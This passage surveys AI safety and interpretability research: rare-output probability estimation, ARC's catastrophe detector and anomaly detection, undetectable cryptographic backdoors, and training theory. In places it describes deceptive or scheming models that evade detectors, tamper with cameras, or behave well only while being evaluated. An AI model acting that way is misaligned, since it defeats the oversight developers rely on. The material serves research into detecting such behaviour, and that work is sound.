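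A weaker claim is that X happens with at most some small probability $p$. To make it precise, someone has to write a program $C$ that checks whether an output is an instance of X, specify $D$, and say whether the randomness comes from the inputs, from sampling the model's output, or from both. A proof could verify the claim, and so could sampling if $p$ is not too small. For smaller probabilities, people would have to rely on an estimation method that has worked on cases where they know the answer.

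#### Making rare events common

The usual method is importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a bad output on one input in a million. Testers construct a new distribution in which those inputs are 100,000 times as common, so that one sample in ten is bad. To compensate, they count each bad sample as $1/100{,}000$ of an occurrence. A thousand samples then contain about 100 bad ones, and the estimate is

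$$\frac{100\times10^{-5}}{1{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

This works well if the new distribution covers every way the bad output can arise. If it almost never produces the inputs for one of those ways, the estimate will usually be too low, and it may be impossible to tell from the samples that anything is missing.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on transformers with one, two and four layers. X was the event that a particular token, such as "tree", got the highest logit. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently, for example from Spanish text or Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method only $2^{16}=65{,}536$ runs, so ordinary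 sampling would usually find no input that produced the token.

Two of the methods used gradients to find inputs that favoured the chosen token, and then applied importance sampling. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, recorded the activations just before the output on ordinary random inputs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. It then applied the presumption of independence to the trained model by treating the parts as independent, so that any first part could be combined with any second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

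Both importance sampling methods beat the decomposition, and all three beat ordinary sampling. That was a disappointing result for ARC's approach, but Wu and Hilton gave a reason to continue with it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Importance sampling would fail on this model because finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible. But treating the hash as random immediately gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of a given output.

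#### How to score an estimate

The ranking of these methods partly depends on the scoring. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, Wu and Hilton used the loss

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

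On the same benchmark, they found that the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the decomposition tended to overestimate. They also tried a method of their own, which approaches the rare event in stages. If half of the simulated activations pass each stage, 30 stages lead to an event with probability $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. This method beat the decomposition or roughly tied with it when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might therefore reasonably choose the decomposition, even if it is less accurate overall.

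#### From single tokens to whole replies

A single token is rarely dangerous, and later work has estimated the probability of whole replies. Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of a model by adding a steering vector to its activations, sample replies from that version, and reweight them. Their estimates agree with brute-force sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 can be enough for a probability around $10^{-4}$. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another.

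Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead change the model's weights until the event becomes common. They tested this on more than 300 events in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-weight Gemma-2, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. For probabilities below $10^{-7}$, in the setting where they could check the answers most reliably, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to change the weights. For GPT-2 events that rare, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

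Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed, so their probability covers only the model's random choices. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead specifies a distribution over prompts. Its method also works on commercial models available only through an API. Its quantitative claims about accuracy cover only probabilities that direct sampling could check.

Every method here has some version of that limit. Researchers can check an estimate of $10^{-9}$ on a small model by brute force, but nobody can check $10^{-15}$ on a large one. The methods also produce estimates, not upper bounds, so they support a claim that the true value is below $p$ only as far as people trust the method.

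#### Correlations and hidden triggers

ARC hopes to do better by using the network's structure. In Hilton's example, testers can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomize the president's name and other details so that the model might treat some combination as genuine. An estimator might then find three neurons that each respond to one detail, and detect that the model would turn harmful if all three were active. This could work even if nobody ever found an input that activates them together.

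Estimators that model one layer at a time can be very inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a network whose first layer computes $h(x)$, a complicated function that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The next layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, but an estimator that doesn't track how the first value was computed will treat the two as independent and estimate a 50% chance of a match. If a network made 20 such comparisons with different functions, the estimated probability that all of them match would be about one in a million, even though they always do. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

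David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, raises a different problem in *Low Probability Estimation*. Suppose a model turns harmful when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3=8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, the probability is $2\times10^{-4}$, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so studying the network's weights may not reveal it. ARC answers that an estimate only has to account for what the model itself has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds that reasonable for catching a model that is planning something, but doubts that it would help predict ordinary misbehaviour.

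He also repeats Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can factor that number today, so any distribution that testers construct will give the right factors an astronomically low probability. An accurate estimate of the probability of bad behavior would then be astronomically low too, although the factors might one day become public. ARC acknowledges the problem, and Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution.

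### Deciding what counts as X

All of this assumes that $C$ detects X. Detecting a single token is trivial. For harmful replies, Angell and colleagues use another language model as a judge, so they estimate the probability that the judge will label a reply harmful.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan that calls for a catastrophe detector, a program that decides whether an action suggested by a powerful model would cause large-scale harm. By default, ARC would build it from a weaker AI that people trust. The weaker AI would get more time than the powerful model, could question it and run experiments, and would flag anything it didn't understand. ARC admits that nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector, and that this one could miss catastrophes or raise false alarms.

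A detector that misses most catastrophes might be tolerable. Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically on one test input in a billion, and the detector notices one such action in a thousand. The model then sets off the detector at a rate of $10^{-12}$. If harmless models set it off at a rate of $10^{-14}$, a good estimator could still tell the deceptive model apart. If strange but harmless outputs set it off at a rate of $10^{-10}$, the estimator could no longer do so. There may also be a kind of catastrophe that the detector can never recognize. A deceptive model that has learned to identify that kind could cause only those catastrophes and never set off the detector. A bound on the probability of an alarm would then be correct, but it would not limit the probability of a catastrophe.

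ARC has given less attention to specifying a useful detector $C$ because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability. It hopes eventually to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are from actions that the model chose in order to look harmless.

### "It does well here for the same reason as in training"

That hope depends on a different kind of statement, which concerns one input at a time. In an interview with Filan (2023), ARC's Mark Xu discussed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual events inside a network that could be signs of a sudden betrayal. Developers start with inputs on which they trust the model to do well, and find an explanation of why it does. After release, an algorithm checks each new output and flags any that the explanation doesn't account for.

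The developer then doesn't have to list everything unacceptable or describe future inputs, but someone has to define what it means for an explanation to account for a single output, and how different the mechanism must be before it counts as a different reason. An algorithm built on those definitions could verify the statement for each input. According to Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC had nothing close to such an algorithm.

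ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. On the trusted inputs, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras so that they still show it, the algorithm should detect that the same picture now appears for a different reason.

Matolcsi worries that harmless changes will cause false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never happened in the trusted set, and the AI protects the diamond with a swarm of its own. He doubts that anyone can define an anomaly in a way that includes tampering but excludes this defence, and he suspects that even an unfamiliar drill could set off an alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. The difference matters because if one harmless input in 10,000 causes an alarm, a billion harmless inputs will cause 100,000 false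 alarms.

ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI is tampering with the cameras, deleting half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may allow the diamond to be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. The test fails if the robber is also tampering with the cameras, because an honest AI that protects only half of them will leave them disagreeing too.

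A scheming model presents the opposite difficulty. It may behave well in training because that is the best way to gain power later, then turn on its developers for the same reason. If the explanation of its behavior in training includes this motive, it also accounts for the betrayal, so the betrayal is not an anomaly.

The method could also miss failures caused by something outside the network. If hospitals stopped treating asthma patients aggressively, the pneumonia model's predictions would become wrong even though the model still made them in the same way.

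ARC has also studied an easier case, in which people have a trusted model that is too slow to use and want to know when a faster model would disagree with it. This makes clear what counts as an anomaly, but Matolcsi thinks it may not make anomalies easier to find. In his example, the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation, and the fast one is an ordinary strong chess program. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the program's activations to parts of an exhaustive search. He still expects anomaly detection to produce some useful techniques, and has more hope for it than for estimating low probabilities.

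### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography limits what anyone can learn from a finished network, even with a perfect definition of X. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that lets whoever knows it control a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

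One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary model. If part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only run the model can't feasibly find any input where it differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. A person reading the weights, however, might notice the signature check.

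Another construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It works only for certain simple networks in which some of the weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The trainer uses a secret key to choose those numbers. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. So for these networks, no efficient method that starts from the weights can reliably establish that there is no backdoor, whether it relies on circuits, features or anything else.

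The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a backdoor. It also leaves open what someone could learn by watching the training. Unlike a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger, a developer who supplies the random numbers knows that they contain no hidden key. ARC's plan to build an explanation alongside the weights relies on a similar idea.

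### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach also assumes that there is always an explanation to find. Eric Neyman of ARC turned a version of this assumption into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map $3n$-bit strings to $3n$-bit strings so that no two inputs give the same output. It concerns the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

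For $n=10$, the strings have 30 bits, and $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, end in ten zeros. A random circuit sends each of these to an output ending in ten zeros with probability $1/1{,}024$, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance that there are none is roughly

$$e^{-1{,}024}\approx10^{-445}.$$

If a circuit nevertheless has the property, it would be absurd to put this down to luck. The conjecture is that there is always a reason, short enough to write down and quick to check. More exactly, there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

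- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The checker doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, a very wide class of "never" claims would need short proofs, and most computer scientists doubt that such proofs always exist.

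If the conjecture is true, a network's striking regularities have explanations, even when those explanations are not proofs and nobody could find them from the weights alone. This is a formal claim similar to the first of Christiano's two bets. It doesn't guarantee that a network has no backdoors, because the conjecture allows the checker to accept a highly structured circuit with one planted exception. Nor does it imply that anyone can find the advice. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of safety research, puts the number of people working on ARC's agenda at between one and ten, and lists follow-up work by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture.

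### Evidence without a guarantee

Neel Nanda expects no guarantees from any kind of safety research, but in his interview with Wiblin he suggested using interpretability to test models before release, monitor them in use, and investigate incidents. In a competition at Anthropic to discover a model's secret objective, for example, the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Nanda's team found that simple probes could identify harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when a jailbreak got past the model's usual refusals. Probes also take little enough computation to run on every request.

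That accuracy is an average over a test set. At the same rate, a billion requests would produce a million errors, and an attacker would look for requests that cause them. Wiblin himself raised the related objection that if researchers understand 90% of what happens in a model, deception could be in the remaining 10%.

Developers publish some of their evidence in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Interpretability can contribute to these reports, as it did in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised its rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. The 8% measures the effect of one intervention on a chosen set of test scenarios. It doesn't bound how often the model misbehaves after release, or establish that when the model behaves well after release, it does so for the same reason as in the tests. But it was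 a good reason not to take the 0% at face value. Such evidence seems better at undermining unjustified trust than at justifying trust, since finding a worrying mechanism is much more informative than failing to find one. It is still needed, because AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, as Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC*.

In the same post, Christiano responds to the idea of combining many safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same actions. Christiano expects monitoring and control methods to break down at around the same point, when people can no longer recognize malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. He gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also warns that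 developers who detect misalignment might have no good way to correct it.

Nanda could answer that Christiano's alternative doesn't exist yet, and that Christiano himself thinks it will probably fall short of its most ambitious goals. A developer deciding on a release this year can use only the evidence that present methods provide. Christiano's argument is a reason to do other research at the same time, and to check that safeguards fail independently before multiplying their failure rates.

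## Laws of training instead of accounts of one network

Circuits, bounds and estimates all describe a network after training. Some researchers would rather explain the training procedure, because it is much simpler than the network it produces.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made this case partly as advice to neuroscientists. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Their argument has three premises:

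1. People need a compact description of a system to understand it in any meaningful way.
2. Networks that match humans at difficult tasks probably have no compact description.
3. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule do have one.

"What does it mean to understand a neural network?" (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) concludes that researchers should study how networks learn, and that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

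### Whether understanding has to be compact

Noughts and crosses illustrates what Lillicrap and Kording mean by compact. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out much of what a strong player knows.

They support the first premise mostly with experience. People who build networks feel that they understand the training code, since they can teach it and adapt it to new problems, but nobody the two authors know feels that way about the weights. The authors acknowledge that humans or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems that aren't compact.

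An explanation of one behaviour can be short even if the whole network has no short description. For example, one sentence can describe how Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A network that stores many arbitrary facts may also have a simple mechanism for looking them up. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of facts about balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and often held by children or clowns. No short rule generates these facts, just as none generates the entries in a telephone directory, but anyone can understand how to look up a number in a directory. ARC's approach doesn't require a short explanation, because an algorithm can use one as long as the network's own list of weights.

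### Whether capable networks resist compression

To support the second premise, Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks that classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset. Researchers couldn't readily shrink them below about 100,000 weights, and people still couldn't understand the smaller networks.

At four bytes each, 100,000 weights take up about as much space as the text of a 70,000-word book. People understand books of that length, but ARC's researchers don't understand a network with 432 weights, so size can't be the only obstacle. The experiments also show only what the compression methods of the time could do.

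Lillicrap and Kording's deeper reason is that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, which is full of peculiarities. This is convincing for facts about balloons but less so for skills such as arithmetic, since the network that learned modular addition used a few trigonometric identities. A large model presumably contains both kinds of knowledge, but nobody knows in what proportion.

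### Whether short training code is enough

The simplest learning rule fits on one line:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla L\big(\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. This rule, the data and the starting weights together determine the trained network completely. The list of trained weights does too, but people can't see what follows from either description. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

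Knowing the training code is also not enough to answer questions about one particular network. Separate runs of the same code produced modular addition networks with different frequencies. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden trigger has to examine that model.

Knowing how a network learns helps people change what it learns. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and further training didn't easily bring it out. This gives people a reason to trust such models without examining their weights, but it applies only to knowledge that developers can identify in the data.

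### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect, because gradients move the weights during training much as forces move objects in physics. The theory should start from the learning rule and predict measurable quantities, mainly averages over many weights or inputs. Like ARC, they prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to bounds on the worst case. They expect the theory to fail for many small or handmade networks, which are the ones researchers have explained most fully.

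Lillicrap and Kording had warned against a similar analogy with physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may have its own role and history. They argued that no short summary could reproduce what a brain can do. Learning mechanics has a more modest aim, since a theory can predict a network's average loss without containing the network's knowledge.

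#### Scaling laws

The best-known regularity concerns the loss on new data. Within a family of architectures, it falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used in training. For the number of weights $N$, the law has the form

$$L(N)\approx aN^{-\alpha},$$

if data and computation aren't the limiting factors. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1. Doubling the number of weights then lowers the loss by about 7%, and halving the loss takes 1,024 times as many weights. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before they train it. Nobody can yet reliably derive the exponent from the data and the architecture.

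Researchers also cannot tell from a forecast of the average loss which abilities a model will have, because some appear abruptly. Barez and colleagues partly address this by training small models further on one task, which makes the ability to do that task appear earlier, and measuring how this effect depends on the amount of extra data. They predicted from small models alone whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

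#### The edge of stability

Another law concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $L(w)=\tfrac12 sw^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. The gradient is $sw$, so one training step gives

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta sw=(1-\eta s)\,w.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, the result depends on $s$ as follows:

| Sharpness $s$ | Factor per step | Weight after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
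|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 |
| 20 | −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 |

The steps settle down if $s$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here, and grow without limit if it is above. In the experiments that Simon and colleagues review, which used the whole dataset for each training step, the sharpness of real networks rose gradually until it was near $2/\eta$ and then stayed there. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 would raise that level from 20 to 40.

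The one-weight example explains where the boundary is, but not why training a real network doesn't diverge there. The curvature of a real network's loss varies from place to place, and when the weights start to oscillate, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. Theorists derived this effect from the third derivatives of the loss, and their predictions closely match the measured paths of the weights. But they have no comparable quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

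#### What interpretability could gain

Some results about training are closer than sharpness to what interpretability researchers want to know, such as how a network recognizes a dog. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant (0.1), its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a large constant (30), the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. Anyone looking for learned features in the lazy network's hidden units would find little more than its random starting weights.

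Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can establish when the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability hold. One such assumption is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues needed an assumption like this to make tests of causal abstraction meaningful, but couldn't justify it. A theory that derived such an assumption from training would justify it.

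In return, interpretability gives theorists precise things to explain. The Fourier features that networks learn for modular arithmetic and the formation of induction heads have prompted mathematical work. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and concede that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

Watching training can also provide evidence that a finished network can't. Ablating an induction head shows that the trained model needs it, but not that its formation gave the model the ability to learn from earlier text. Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues tested whether it did by changing the architecture so that the induction mechanism, which normally takes two layers, could form in one. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models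 acquired it earlier.

### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory applies to models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. ReLU networks are an example, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. The theory defines a quantity that researchers can try to estimate for a particular network at any point in training.

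Let $w^*$ be the weights at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the exponent $\lambda$ that name. The table shows three losses with two weights each.

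| Loss | Minimum $w^*$ | $\lambda$ | When $\epsilon$ becomes 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 | The volume becomes 16 times smaller |
| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ | $(1,1)$ | 1/2 | The volume becomes 4 times smaller |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | $(0,0)$ | 1/4 | The volume becomes 2 times smaller |

In the second row, doubling one weight and halving the other changes nothing, so the two weights act like one. $\lambda$ can also be read as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. It is therefore a kind of description length, but a low value doesn't mean a person could read the description.

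#### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure the volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps the weights from wandering off. The estimate depends on how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average loss nearby}-\text{loss at }w^*\Big),$$

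where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the factor in front is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The method was accurate on deep linear networks, which have no non-linear steps, with up to 100 million weights. Mathematicians know the true values for those networks but for few others, though *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for another class of small networks. Lau and colleagues also tried the method on ResNet18, an image classifier. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Most of these networks couldn't be told apart by their training loss, because it had fallen to zero.

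#### Stages of training

The theory also gives a reason to expect learning in stages. In Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, the preferred region is approximately the one with the lowest

$$nL+\lambda\ln n.$$

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and $\lambda=10$, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda=30$. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 179 and 307, which favors the simple solution. With 100,000 they are about 11,115 and 10,345, which favors the complex one. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples.

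In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated the connection as an analogy, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and training time is not the number of examples, and tested whether it was useful. They estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of a language model with about three million weights, and used the plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which words follow which, then common longer phrases, and in the next two stages it formed the attention heads of the induction circuit. Most stages matched a change of this kind, and a small transformer trained on regression problems gave similar results.

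However, the coefficient did not show what had changed, so Hoogland and colleagues had to measure the model's attention heads and predictions separately to find out what it had learned. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although the coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

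These estimates can be unreliable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for the same model varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only if researchers keep those settings fixed. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports values in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of weights, and calls these values unrealistic. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can give plausible but wrong results without obvious warning, whereas a modified version fails visibly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, estimates the local volume itself and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss.

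### How long the right statements take to find

Spencer Becker-Kahn argues in *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* that reliable interpretability for large models may need much better general mathematics, which will take a long time to develop. Finding a correct, rigorous statement is slow even before anyone tries to prove it. Researchers make informal observations much faster, so mathematicians tend to add rigour to what others have already noticed.

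Becker-Kahn thinks that the best applied mathematics works differently. His main example is algebraic topology, the study of shapes using algebra. It starts from intuitive ideas, such as the idea that a space may have room for a sphere but not for the solid ball inside it. To make these ideas rigorous, mathematicians had to start with small details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle. The theory they eventually built let them study shapes that nobody could picture. He infers that useful early theorems about networks may look nothing like answers to questions about safety, and that experienced researchers would have to commit to the work for many years.

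Engineering practice changes in the meantime, and Becker-Kahn accepts that this makes it harder to choose the right level of generality. A theorem about one architecture may be obsolete by the time someone proves it. Laws that hold across architectures are less likely to become obsolete this way, and researchers have observed the edge of stability in several architectures.

Trained networks may also lack laws of the required kind. Becker-Kahn worries that physics may owe its success to something about nature that trained networks don't share. One commenter answered that networks are natural systems too. Another, who had worked in molecular systems biology, agreed that networks might resemble nature but said that much of biology has proved hard to predict precisely. A third doubted that rigorous theory had produced any significant practical results in deep learning. Becker-Kahn shared some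 of that concern but saw progress over the previous five years, including the mathematics of lazy training.

He says his plan is for people who expect powerful AI to take a long time. Simon and colleagues likewise expect answers to their main open questions within about a decade, whereas Nanda and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive before then. Engineers can already use some results. They can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one, because theorists worked out how the rate should change with width. This also helps developers build capable models more cheaply. When a commenter raised this risk, Becker-Kahn agreed that work on how networks function advances capabilities as well as safety.
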